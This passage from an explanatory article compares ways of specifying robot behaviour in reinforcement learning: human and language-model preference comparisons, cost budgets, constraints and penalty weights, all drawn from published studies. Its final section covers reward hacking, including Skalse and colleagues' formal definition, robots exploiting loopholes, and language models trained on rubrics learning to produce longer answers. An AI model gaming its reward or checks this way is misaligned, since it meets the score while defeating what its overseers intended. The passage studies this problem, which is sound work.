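2. The algorithm selects pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour and shows them to the judge.
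3. The preference model retrains on all the answers so far.

Christiano and colleagues chose which pairs of clips to ask about by training three preference models on different samples of the answers and picking the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Collecting answers throughout training mattered more. When they collected answers only at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

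### What a pair of clips teaches

Suppose two people compare whole shifts of the delivery robot. Without ever saying so, both value a shift at earnings − w × close passes. A shopkeeper has w = 0.5 and a pedestrian has w = 2. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts these answers:

| Choice | Shopkeeper | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Route A over route B | 97% | 2% |
| Route A over the dock | 99% | under 0.1% |
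| Route B over the dock | 82% | 0.2% |

A preference model trained on the shopkeeper's answers sends the robot through the crowd, and one trained on the pedestrian's answers keeps it at the dock. The weight is now implicit in the answers, and the designer may not know its value. If each person supplies half the answers, their opinions almost cancel out. The fitted scores of the three options then differ by at most a quarter of a point, with the dock slightly ahead, so a few stray answers could decide what the robot does.

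Now suppose the designer shows the shopkeeper and the pedestrian two shifts on route A that both earned 10, one with eight close passes and the other with twelve. The shopkeeper picks the quieter shift 88% of the time and the pedestrian almost always does, so the preference model learns that fewer close passes are better. It doesn't learn how many deliveries a quiet shift is worth, because both shifts earned the same. The designer still has to combine this style score with the earnings, using a weight or a limit, but can at least see that weight or limit and change it.

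Comparisons of whole shifts have one advantage over a penalty weight, because they can teach a robot to take route B, which no value of w could select. A judge who gets more annoyed with each additional close pass, like the designer with the squared penalty, values the three options at 0, 1.5 and 0. This judge picks route B over either alternative 82% of the time, and a robot trained on those answers will take it.

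### The backflip

The best-known example of the method is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg and three joints. Christiano and colleagues trained it to flip, land upright and repeat using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime.

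The team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height, its motor power and its backward movement. The robot did flip, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant". The researchers judged this by eye, and they had also supplied the comparisons. Another team might have written a better formula in the same two hours. Still, the formula has no term for landing well or looking tidy, and a judge can consider both without defining them.

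The method also worked on tasks with a known reward, where its results are easier to check. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human answers nearly matched training on the true reward. Each answer took about three to five seconds. The evidence from human judges is limited, though, because Christiano and colleagues ran each task with them only once.

### How many comparisons does a style need?

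*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons needed in two ways. It first rewarded the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, because an untrained robot twitches at random and a judge has little reason to prefer one twitch to another. It also recalculated the rewards for all the agent's past experience whenever the preference model changed, so the agent could keep learning from old attempts.

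| Behaviour | Study | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper: repeated backflips | Christiano and colleagues | 900 |
| Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner: moving forward on one leg | Christiano and colleagues | 800 |
| Racing game: keeping level with other cars | Christiano and colleagues | about 1,300 |
| Hopper: backflip | Lee and colleagues | 50 |
| Four-legged robot: waving a front leg | Lee and colleagues | 200 |
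| Two-legged robot: walking naturally | Lee and colleagues | 200 |

The drop from 900 to 50 answers for the backflip is only a rough guide to progress, since neither team scored the quality of the flips and both relied on the researchers as judges. In a more controlled test, a program answered the questions using the benchmark's true reward. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on that reward in three walking and running tasks. The earlier method did not match its own comparison agent, even with more answers.

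Of these examples, the natural walk comes closest to testing only how a robot moves. A robot trained on the benchmark's reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg, whereas one trained on 200 human comparisons used both legs.

In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) needed as few as four queries because their judges had much less to specify. A policy trained in advance produces many gaits, controlled by five numbers: speed, body pitch and one number each for trotting, pacing and bounding. When a user asks for a "happy" walk, a language model proposes several settings, and the user ranks the resulting gaits. The algorithm then fits the five numbers to the ranking without retraining the policy.

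In simulation, with a program doing the ranking, the fitted settings had a mean squared error of 0.223, compared with 0.455 for ranking random gaits and 0.821 for using the language model's settings directly. In a user study, people preferred the method's gaits 76% of the time. Clark and colleagues explain that language is imprecise here because most people can't describe how pacing differs from trotting, though they can say which they like. The low count depends on someone having chosen the five numbers beforehand, so the method can't produce a style that needs a sixth.

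### Asking about one quality at a time

Robots that handle objects have the same difficulty as the shopkeeper and the pedestrian. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. When people are asked which attempt is better overall, they have to weigh hygiene against success, and their answers are inconsistent.

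Torne and colleagues let people name the qualities they want to compare, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better attempt on each. For the toast task, people gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs of recordings, using 41 labels for the qualities. Collecting these answers was about 50% faster per answer than asking for overall preferences, because a person who has watched two recordings can answer several questions about them. A single preference model takes a recording and the name of a quality, and scores the recording on that quality.

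The policy then learns to reproduce past attempts given their scores, and at test time an operator asks for high scores. This keeps the qualities separate up to deployment. Across four tasks on a real robot arm, with 20 trials per task, the method beat the next best method by 38 percentage points. When laying a table, robots trained only on success put plates in the right place but often dropped them.

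The advantage was less consistent in simulation. When the task was to put two objects in the right containers, the policy with separate scores succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a method given a matching number of overall comparisons, and the margins of error overlap. The gap was much wider when the robot had to combine qualities. In the recordings, the robot placed a nut quickly on the left peg and slowly on the right one, and only the policy with separate scores learned to place the nut quickly on the right.

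The questions people chose also changed during training. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, they first asked whether it had made each fold. Once it folded reliably, they asked about wrinkles and alignment. Overall comparisons probably change in a similar way, because once every attempt succeeds, people can only compare how well the robot did the task.

### Language models as judges

A language model can make the comparisons instead of a person. *LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o mini a written description of the desired behaviour and pairs of recordings from a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings were lists of numbers, including the body's speed, height and tilt and which feet were on the ground. *LAPP* avoided video because the available models interpreted it poorly and were slow and expensive to run. The prompt told the model to adapt its standards as training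 progressed, so that standing up could count as an achievement early on.

The training reward was

r = r_task + β × r_preference

where β was 1 in every task but one. The preference model was trained to expect random answers 15% of the time, and the language model cost about $2.50 to $3 per training run.

In one experiment, the robot had to walk at 1.5 m/s with either quick or slow steps. The table compares LAPP with an expert's reward, which didn't specify step frequency, and with Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward as code.

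| Training | Quick steps requested (steps/s) | Slow steps requested (steps/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's reward | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Eureka | 3.06 | 2.38 |
| LAPP | 4.54 | 1.67 |

The robot also learned to bound, with its front feet landing together and then its back feet. For both styles, the preference model needed several past steps as input, since a rhythm can't be detected from a single instant. But step frequency is easy to count, and Jian and colleagues measured bounding with a short formula, so an engineer could have rewarded either style directly. These experiments show that a language model's preferences can convey an instruction to a robot, but don't test styles that nobody can measure.

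The backflip is stronger evidence, because a good formula for it is hard to write. LAPP trained a four-legged robot in a realistic simulation to rotate a full 360°. The robot's average maximum rotation was 49° with the expert's reward alone and 53° with Eureka. Under all three methods, the robot first learned to jump, sometimes started in mid-air and trained with a lighter body. LAPP also needed β = 50 for this task, because some terms of the expert's reward were large.

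In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the expert's reward and asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, about speed, stability and smoothness separately. They trained each preference model on 500 pairs of recordings. On 100 test pairs, a single overall ranking agreed with the expert's full reward 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. With a separate prompt for each quality and a majority vote over repeated answers, the rankings agreed with the matching part of the expert's reward 88% of the time for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. On flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles, simulated robots trained this way did at least as well as those trained on the expert's reward.

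Chen and colleagues replaced the ten terms of the expert's reward with three scores, but had to weight those by hand. They weighted speed, stability and smoothness in the ratio 1.5:1:0.1 on flat ground, and raised smoothness to 0.25 on stairs. They found that the exact values mattered little as long as speed and stability had the larger weights. Some trade-offs remain in the wording of the prompts. The smoothness prompt sets a priority by telling the model to prefer a robot that doesn't stumble, even if its actions are slightly less smooth.

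### What the judge can see

Comparisons can teach only what the judge notices. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for high torque from their robotics tasks because nobody can see torque in a video. A person watching two clips of the delivery robot likewise can't tell in which one it used more electricity. A designer who wants to save energy has to show the electricity use next to each clip or control it separately, for example by setting a limit on it.

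This matters now that vision-language models, which process both images and text, are used to evaluate robot arms. According to *SPEAR* (2026), these models typically score an image by how closely it matches a written description of the goal. Alternatively, a vision-language model can compare pairs of images, and its answers can be used to train a reward model. *SPEAR* uses comparisons, but aims to use fewer queries and allows the vision-language model to abstain. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a simulated arm learns to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. The arm is transparent during training, which stops it from blocking the view and keeps the evaluation focused on whether the task is complete. That helps with success, but provides little evidence for evaluating style, such as whether the arm eased the drawer open or yanked it.

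### When comparisons work better than demonstrations

Comparisons work better than demonstrations when people can recognize a style but can't perform it. Examples include Hopper's backflip and a "happy" walk for a four-legged robot. To demonstrate the walk in Clark and colleagues' system, users would have to set its five numbers correctly, which they don't know how to do.

A good recording, where one exists, usually contains far more information than human comparisons do. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, so the 900 comparisons for the backflip provide at most about 900 bits. Escontrela and colleagues used 4.5 seconds of dog movement, which specifies the position of every joint at many moments.

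A recording can also show the agent something it has never done. Judges can only choose between the clips they are shown, so if the robot never leaves the ground, they cannot convey a flip through their choices. Lee and colleagues dealt with this through exploration, and Jian and colleagues by teaching the robot to jump first. Others have started from demonstrations and refined the result with comparisons, which works only if somebody can supply a rough demonstration.

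## How much tuning does each method need?

Recordings and comparisons cost people time, but so do weights and budgets, and a method that reduces one kind of work may add another. Specifying path quality involves four jobs:

- Choosing what to measure. Someone decides, for example, that a close pass is any approach within half a metre, and writes the code that detects it.
- Setting the level. Someone decides how much of the measured feature is acceptable, or how much it matters compared with the task.
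- Adjusting the algorithm. Someone finds learning rates and other settings that make training work.
- Collecting data. Someone records movements or asks people to compare clips.

For the delivery robot, the work divides like this:

| Method | What to measure | Level | Algorithm | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Close passes | A penalty weight | Usual settings | None |
| Cost budget | Close passes | A number per shift | Usual settings, plus those that enforce the budget | None |
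| Demonstrations | Features to compare with the recording | A weight between task and style | Usual settings, plus those of the discriminator | Recordings |
| Comparisons | Whatever the judge can see | A weight between task and style, if the task has its own reward | Usual settings, plus those of the preference model | Answers |

### Searching for penalty weights

Roy and colleagues, working at the video-game company Ubisoft, measured how quickly the search for weights grows. Their character had to reach a goal on a small map called Arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination.

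| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the goal, so all seven marker weights met that requirement on their own. But lava often lies in the way, and when the lava requirement was added, only two of those weights still worked with any of the seven lava weights. Adding a requirement can spoil a weight that the designer has already chosen, so tuning one requirement at a time is unreliable.

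A grid search is also an inefficient way to find weights. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search strategy would reduce the work. But each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations by seven, so a grid for five requirements would take 16,807 runs.

The team also had to set levels with the grid search, because they needed the figures of 90% and 99% to tell which of the 343 policies were acceptable. Using a penalty weight only delays that decision until someone has to judge the results.

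### Entering the frequencies as budgets

Roy and colleagues already had those figures, so they gave them directly to a Lagrangian algorithm, using indicator costs that count how often a behaviour occurs. They tested five requirements one at a time: the three from the grid search, a speed limit, and staying on the ground at least 60% of the time. In every case, the agent met the requirement and learned to reach the goal within 3 million steps. Limiting jumps hardly slowed learning, but avoiding lava made the task much harder.

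The algorithm searched for a weight during training, so the designer no longer had to. It updated the multiplier every 2,000 steps, or about 1,500 times per run, whereas each grid search run tested one fixed combination.

The team then imposed all five requirements at once and trained for 10 million steps. The agent didn't learn to reach the goal. It settled on a trivial behaviour that met all five requirements, much as the delivery robot can meet any budget for close passes by staying at the dock. To learn to reach the goal, the agent would first have had to break some of the budgets.

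### Preventing the budgets from crowding out the task

Part of the problem came from the rescaling that Roy and colleagues use to stop the multipliers from growing without limit. They calculate each multiplier as

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k rises while the agent is over budget k, and a₀ is a constant. The main reward gets the remaining weight, λ₀ = 1 − (λ₁ + … + λ_K).

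The drawback is that each additional requirement reduces the weight on the main reward. If a₀ = 0 and every z_k has risen to 2, the main reward keeps 12% of the weight with one requirement and 2.6% with five. With five, the agent therefore has little reason to move towards the goal until it has met the budgets.

To fix this, the team also required the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The trivial behaviour then breaks a requirement, so the multiplier for success rises until the agent tries something else. With this addition, the agent met all five budgets and reached the goal.

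Success is a sparse signal, though, because an agent that never arrives learns nothing about which direction to go. The main reward is more informative, since it includes a small payment for getting closer. Roy and colleagues therefore let the main reward borrow the success multiplier:

weight on the main reward = max(λ₀, λ_success)

They call this a bootstrap constraint. In the example above, if z for success is also 2, the weight on the main reward rises from about 2% to 16%. Once the agent succeeds often enough, the success multiplier can fall and the main reward goes back to its own weight. With this constraint, the agent learned the task much faster and still met the budgets at the end. The method also worked with another standard learning algorithm.

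The designer must also choose the required success rate. Roy and colleagues explain that a strict requirement prioritises the task, while a lax one only helps the agent move away from its initial behaviour.

The comparison with the grid search is not exact, because its 343 runs lasted 3 million steps each and the runs with five budgets lasted 10 million. Some of the fixed weights might have worked with longer training. Even so, the 343 runs total about a billion steps, about a hundred times as many as one run with budgets.

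### Moving to a larger map

Roy and colleagues also trained an agent in OpenWorld, a map about 30,000 times larger than the agent, with mountains, multi-storey buildings and pads that throw the agent into the air. With four budgets and the bootstrap constraint, the agent learned the task and met its requirements within 50 million steps. Some settings differed from those in Arena.

| Setting | Arena | OpenWorld |
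|---|---|---|
| Required success rate | 99% | 80% |
| Most time allowed on lava | 1% | 0.1% |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Learning rate of the multipliers | 0.03 | 0.00005 |
| Steps between multiplier updates | 2,000 | 1 |

The learning rates differ less than they appear to. The multipliers in OpenWorld change at every step, so their speed per step is only about three times that in Arena. With budgets, the team didn't have to search for penalty weights, but it still had to choose these values and adjust the algorithm. In preliminary experiments, the multipliers overshot when they were updated very often using many old samples, so the team looked for a compromise.

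### One set of limits for seven robots

Walking robots have to meet far more requirements than a video-game character. Kim and colleagues at KAIST list earlier projects whose rewards had between 6 and 14 terms, and say that balancing such terms often takes several months. They reduced the reward to three terms, for following the commanded speed, using little torque and changing actions smoothly, and handled the other requirements with eleven constraints.

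The researchers used this specification to train six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas in simulation. The robots weighed between 11 and 135 kilograms. Of the three reward coefficients, the researchers changed only the one for torque. They first used a formula to adjust it for the robot's mass, then corrected it after watching the robot move. The corrected values still varied thirtyfold, from 0.001 for Atlas to 0.03 for the small Mini-cheetah.

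The three reward terms and eleven constraints add up to fourteen quantities, while the reward that Kim and colleagues wrote for comparison had twelve. Using constraints therefore did not reduce the number of things the designer had to measure, but it gave most of the numbers a physical meaning. For example, to make a robot lift its feet at least 10 centimetres, an engineer enters 0.1 metres.

The values for these limits came from several places:

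| Feature | Source of the limit |
|---|---|
| Joint speed and torque | The file that describes the robot's hardware |
| Joint angles | Equivalent ranges for all four-legged robots; for Atlas's hips, a range chosen by hand from online videos |
| Timing of the footsteps | A pattern that the engineers chose, such as a trot |
| Foot clearance and body height | Adjusted by hand to the robot's size |
| Sliding of the feet | Logs from training; 0.2 m/s for four-legged robots and 0.5 m/s for Atlas |
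| Unwanted body movement | Logs from training; the same for all robots |

Only the top row is automatic. The bottom two rows required the kind of preliminary training that Roy's team wanted to avoid, because an engineer can know that a limit is in metres per second without knowing how much sliding is normal. The trot is a choice of style, and the engineers had to know in advance when each foot should touch the ground.

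### Settings that carry over between robots

The learning algorithm needed little further tuning once it worked. Kim and colleagues used the barrier method with adaptive thresholds, which temporarily loosen a limit when the policy exceeds it.

The method is insensitive to units because it sets each temporary limit above the current cost by a fixed fraction α of the final limit d. With a barrier of sharpness t, the slope at a temporary limit is 1/(t × α × d). Recording foot speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second makes the cost and its limit 100 times larger and the slope 100 times smaller, so the pressure on the policy stays the same. With a fixed penalty, the engineer would have to divide the weight by 100.

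The engineers used t = 100 and α = 0.02 for all seven robots, without having to find new settings for each one. When they made either value ten times larger, the robot broke its limit on unwanted body movement, reaching about 0.45 against a limit of 0.35. With t ten times smaller, it stayed well within every limit but followed commands less accurately.

### Comparisons with hand-tuned rewards

Kim and colleagues tested whether limits transfer better than penalties. They carefully tuned a twelve-term reward for their own robot, Raibo, then applied both the reward and the constraints to Anymal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. They changed no coefficients except through the automatic mass correction. When trained with constraints, Anymal C followed commands about as well as Raibo did. When trained with the reward, it followed them poorly, and its joints moved far from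 their normal positions. The penalty that had prevented this on Raibo was too weak on Anymal C.

This is good evidence that limits save work when an engineer moves to a new robot. It is weaker evidence about the first robot, for which both specifications needed tuning. On Raibo, the reward-only policy initially followed commands better than the constrained policy, with an error of 0.359 compared with 0.498. The team traced the gap to the formula for the speed reward. Their own method already had eleven constraints, but its main reward still needed some engineering, and its error fell to 0.367 after they changed the formula and two coefficients.

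Kim and colleagues also went through the steps an engineer would take on a simpler task, getting a robot to trot faster than 1 m/s. At first the robot bumped its body, slid its feet and used the wrong gait. They corrected these faults one at a time, once with penalties and once with limits.

| Method | Rounds of training | Speed reward | Foot sliding (m/s) | Gait mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | 9 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
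| Limits | 3 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.024 |

With limits, each fault took one round. With penalties, the engineer raised the weight on body contact from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000. For foot sliding, the engineer started at 1 again, went up to 10,000, and then went back to 1,000 because the robot had slowed down. Someone who had learned from body contact to start at 10,000 would have needed six rounds instead of nine. The same people also played both engineers and knew which result they hoped for. The example illustrates why limits are easier to set, but the ratio of nine rounds to three does not measure how much time they save.

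Each round of tuning can take a long time. In the main experiments, training the first version of a policy took about 24 hours, and training the version that ran on the robot took another 8.

### Penalty weights for changing lanes

In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) searched more thoroughly for fixed weights. Their simulated car had to drive close to its desired speed on a motorway, keep right when there was room and avoid changing lanes too often. Their method excludes forbidden actions both when the car drives and when the algorithm estimates the value of future actions. They compared it with penalties in the reward and with penalties in the training loss.

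The search for each of these two alternatives covered 50 random combinations of weights and took 62.5 million training updates, 25 times as many as one final training run. Every combination produced a car that either was fast but broke many rules or obeyed most rules but was slow. The constrained method was the only one that met all the requirements at every step, and its car was also fast.

The search was still unequal because each combination got only half as much training as the final policies, which could favour weights that work early over weights that work best after full training. The rules for keeping right also differed. Kalweit and colleagues' constrained method required the car to keep right only when it had a gap of at least ten seconds in both lanes, but the penalty in the reward grew with every lane to the left, whether or not the right lane was free. Changing the penalty's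 weight can't remove this difference. The penalties in the loss used the same rules as the constrained method, so they are a fairer comparison.

The constrained method needed no search over weights, but the team had to write the rules, which is much of the work of describing good driving. The keep-right rule has a counterpart in German traffic law, but the team chose the ten-second gap and the limit of two lane changes in ten seconds. The safety rule also relied on a model that predicts how surrounding traffic will move.

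### Using constraints for the whole task

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, set the reward to zero and expressed the whole task as constraints. The objective becomes

maximise λ₁G₁(π) + … + λ_M G_M(π)

where G_m(π) is positive if the policy π meets requirement m with room to spare and negative if it falls short. This has the form of a weighted sum, but the Lagrangian algorithm sets the weights.

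The researchers, all at Sony companies, used the method to make a robot with six telescopic legs stand up. Each leg joint had to end within 0.001 radians or metres of its target. The robot also had to avoid falling, keep its body off the floor, swing its legs no faster than 2 radians per second and finish level. In simulation, they compared the method with five hand-written rewards, using only the requirements for the final pose and for not falling. From the two starting poses they show, the final pose scored between 0.42 and 0.75 with the hand-written rewards and 0.93 with the constraints, where 1 is perfect.

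The five rewards used different formulas for the pose but the same penalty for falling. Ishihara and colleagues don't describe a search over the weights, and they don't claim that every possible reward would fail. Their result therefore shows that five reasonable attempts failed, which is weaker evidence than Kalweit's team got from trying 50 combinations.

Some of the work shifted to designing the algorithm. Ishihara and colleagues built one that learned the task faster than an existing constrained method given the same requirements, and two other existing methods failed to learn it. They also started training near the upright position and gradually made the starting poses harder.

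The team also trained the robot with some requirements left out to see what each contributed. With limits only on the pose and falling, the fastest leg swing was 3.0 radians per second. When the team added the rule against touching the floor, the robot touched it less, but its fastest swing was 8.9. The algorithm balances only the requirements that people think to include, and the fastest swing fell to 1.1 once the speed limit was among them.

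The multipliers that weight the pose, floor and leg-swing requirements were still rising late in training, which Ishihara and colleagues take as a sign that these requirements were hard to meet. When multipliers are still rising, the final balance depends partly on how fast they rise and when training stops, so the designer has chosen a trade-off through the solver settings, perhaps without intending to.

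Constraints alone also suit only tasks with a clear standard, because they provide no training signal for further improvement once the robot meets them all. Ishihara and colleagues recommend adding a reward for tasks such as walking as fast as possible.

### Recalculating the weights near a limit

A multiplier needs a learning rate because it changes gradually. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, instead calculate the weights directly from how close the robot is to its limits. Their method, ROGER, computes

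Δ = min(1, (R₁/τ₁)² + (R₂/τ₂)² + …)

where R_i is an estimate of penalty i that allows for uncertainty, and τ_i is its limit. The task gets a weight of 1 − Δ, and the penalties share Δ in proportion to their squared ratios.

Suppose a walking robot may tilt by up to 0.2 radians. If it tilts by 0.1 sideways and not forwards, Δ is 0.25, so the task keeps three quarters of the weight. If it tilts by 0.1 in both directions, the task keeps half. At the limit, the task has no weight and training only reduces the tilt. ROGER repeats this calculation for every moment of the stride, using recent attempts.

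The designer chooses the limits and how many standard deviations to allow for uncertainty. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong compared the method with several others on a simulated 60-kilogram robot. They tuned the others with a grid search, which makes this one of the fairer tests of automatic weights. Another method in the comparison, CRPO, stops optimizing for the task whenever a penalty exceeds its limit by more than a tolerance.

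| Method | Steps over the tilt limit during training | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned fixed penalty | 3 in 25,000 | about 0.3 |
| CRPO | 0 in 25,000 | about 0.3 |
| ROGER | 1 in 50,000 | 0.6 |

A fixed penalty could therefore keep the robot almost as steady as ROGER did, if someone had found the right weight, but the robot was slower. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong report a 50% gain in speed from ROGER, although their speeds imply that the robot was about twice as fast. Without any penalty, the robot was as fast as with ROGER but exceeded the tilt limit most of the time.

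A real robot of the same type then learned to walk from scratch in about an hour. It reached 0.3 m/s and didn't fall in any of five trials. Saving training runs matters most on real robots, since a grid search on a heavy one would take weeks and probably break it. But the robot failed at first on a field of steps, so the team had to start it with a gait that already lifted its feet.

In ROGER, a penalty's limit marks what is acceptable and also works as a weight. The penalty affects training well below its limit, and halving the limit makes the ratio (R/τ)² four times larger at the same tilt. The method's theory assumes that the best behaviour has penalties close to zero, which is reasonable for tilting but not for the torque a robot needs to walk. ROGER still worked with a torque limit in tests on a simulated hopping robot.

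### What recordings and answers save

Demonstrations reduce the number of constraints the designer has to write. Kim and colleagues needed eleven constraints and a timetable for the feet to get a natural gait, and a few seconds of dog movement can replace most of these. But somebody has to record the movement and fit it to the robot's body, and the designer still has to choose which features to compare and how to weigh style against the task.

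Limits often make it easier to change the style later. Kim and colleagues turned a trot into a bound by changing only the timing pattern, and made the robot crawl under an obstacle by changing only the ranges for its body height and hip joints. With demonstrations, each new gait would normally need a new recording. Kim and colleagues similarly object that a robot trained this way can only produce motions like those in the available data.

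Comparisons require no formula or recording, but a designer who changes the desired style needs new answers. A few hundred answers can take less than an hour, which may be preferable to days of adjusting penalties. The two are hard to compare, however, because the first is mostly people's time and the second is mostly computing time.

A search over weights is also easier to automate when the requirement is numerical. Roy's team could do 343 training runs and use a program to check which agents had stayed off the lava. If the requirement is that a walk should look natural, no such program exists unless somebody first trains one on recordings or answers. Without one, a person has to watch every result to choose the weight between task and style.

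## How can an agent exploit each specification?

A program that scores how natural a walk looks can replace the person who watches every result. But a robot trained on that score learns whatever raises it, which may include movements no person would call natural. When this happens, the robot exploits the specification, because it scores well without achieving the score's purpose.

This is what researchers mean by reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping categories. In some cases the scoring rule is flawed, as when the delivery robot passes people at 51 centimetres and registers no close passes. In others the rule is reasonable but the environment has a loophole, as when the walking robot vibrated its legs to exploit an inaccurate simulator. A flawed rule needs rewriting, while a loophole is usually fixed by changing the simulator.

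### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions. One is the true reward, which captures what the designer wants. The other is the proxy, which is what the designer wrote down. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Suppose the delivery robot's proxy is its earnings, and the designer wants earnings minus two for each close pass. Moving from the dock to route A raises the proxy from 0 to 10 and lowers the true reward from 0 to −10, so this pair is hackable.

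A reward that leaves something out isn't always hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because switching from one choice of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If it counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would prefer the other two.

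Even the safe case depends on the robot not randomising. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. It scores 0.5 on the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom, and 1.5 on the true reward. A policy that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the agent can use any policy, including randomised ones, then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Randomising lets the agent exchange tiny amounts of one thing for another, so if the two rewards have different exchange rates, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy.

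Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if training would never find the policies in question. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Hackability therefore means that an agent might exploit the reward, and experiments are needed to measure how often agents do.

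### How hard training pushes

Skalse and colleagues suggest constrained reinforcement learning and imitation learning as alternatives to maximising a reward, but both still rely on proxies. For example, a count of close passes is a proxy for consideration towards pedestrians, and a discriminator's score is a proxy for resemblance to a dog. The methods differ in how far training optimises each proxy.

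| Method | What training pushes | When the pressure stops |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Every term | Never |
| Cost budget | The cost and the main reward | For the cost, when the agent stays within budget without effort; for the main reward, never |
| Style reward | The discriminator's score | At a ceiling for each step, but the steps add up |
| Preference model | The predicted preference | When training ends, unless the designer adds a limit |

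### What a weighted sum will pay for

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one term outweighs any amount of harm on another. With w = 0.5, the delivery robot scores 5 on route A. If a street festival offered earnings of 100 and 150 close passes, the score would be 100 − 75 = 25, and the robot would go to the festival every day. The designer chose w with ten close passes in mind, but the formula gives each pass the same weight when there are 150. The squared penalty considered earlier would give the festival a score of −2,150.

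The driving rewards that favoured a crash over staying parked have this flaw in theory, because the reward for progress before the crash exceeds the penalty for crashing. Language models provide an example with trained agents. Developers often score a model's answers against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that require something to be present in the answer. Longer answers met more of these criteria, but not more of those that require something to be absent. Training made the answers longer. The criteria for what to leave out carried so little weight that the points gained by covering more could easily exceed any points lost through the extra words.

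A poor result on one term can come from failed training rather than exploitation. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language models trained to write process models, which are formal descriptions of how a procedure works. When the researchers gave correct syntax 60% of the reward's weight, a Llama model's syntax score fell from 0.926 to 0.662, while a Qwen model's hardly changed. An agent exploiting that reward would have raised its syntax score at the expense of the other terms. The Llama model instead settled into a narrow range of outputs that mostly broke the rules.

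### Three ways around a budget

A cost budget rules out the festival because 150 close passes exceed any budget the designer is likely to set. The agent can still do three things the designer may not want.

An agent can use everything a constraint allows. With five close passes allowed, the delivery robot averages five, even if the last one adds almost nothing to its reward. Bohez and colleagues' walking humanoid had to meet a minimum standard instead, and once it was moving, its performance stayed almost exactly at that minimum.

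An agent can also shift the harm to a quantity that no constraint limits. For example, when Ishihara and colleagues required their six-legged robot not to touch the floor, it swung its legs much faster until they limited leg speed too.

Lastly, the agent can satisfy a cost's definition without serving its purpose, as the hypothetical delivery robot does at 51 centimetres. The closest real case is the Minitaur, whose average-speed requirement allowed it to alternate between going too fast and too slowly during training.

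A budget gives the robot less reason to cheat than a penalty does only if the budget is easy enough to meet. Under the penalty with w = 0.5, passing at 51 centimetres raises the score of route A from 5 to 10. Under a budget of five, the same trick raises the robot's earnings from 5, for the mixture of route A and the dock, to 10, for route A every day, so the incentive is 5 in both cases. Under a budget of twelve, route A is within the limit without the trick, so the trick gains nothing, though it would still raise the score under the penalty.

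Adding a budget also doesn't make the main reward any harder to exploit. A walking robot that exploits its reward by vibrating its legs could keep doing so within a generous torque limit. Conversely, Roy and colleagues' agent met all five of its requirements but ignored its task.

### A style bonus that discourages finishing

The style reward in AMP lies between 0 and 1 at every step, and Escontrela and colleagues multiplied it by 0.65. A ceiling on each step might seem to prevent the robot from gaining too much from style, but it doesn't limit the total. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.65 on every step of an endless episode is worth

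0.65 / (1 − 0.99) = 65

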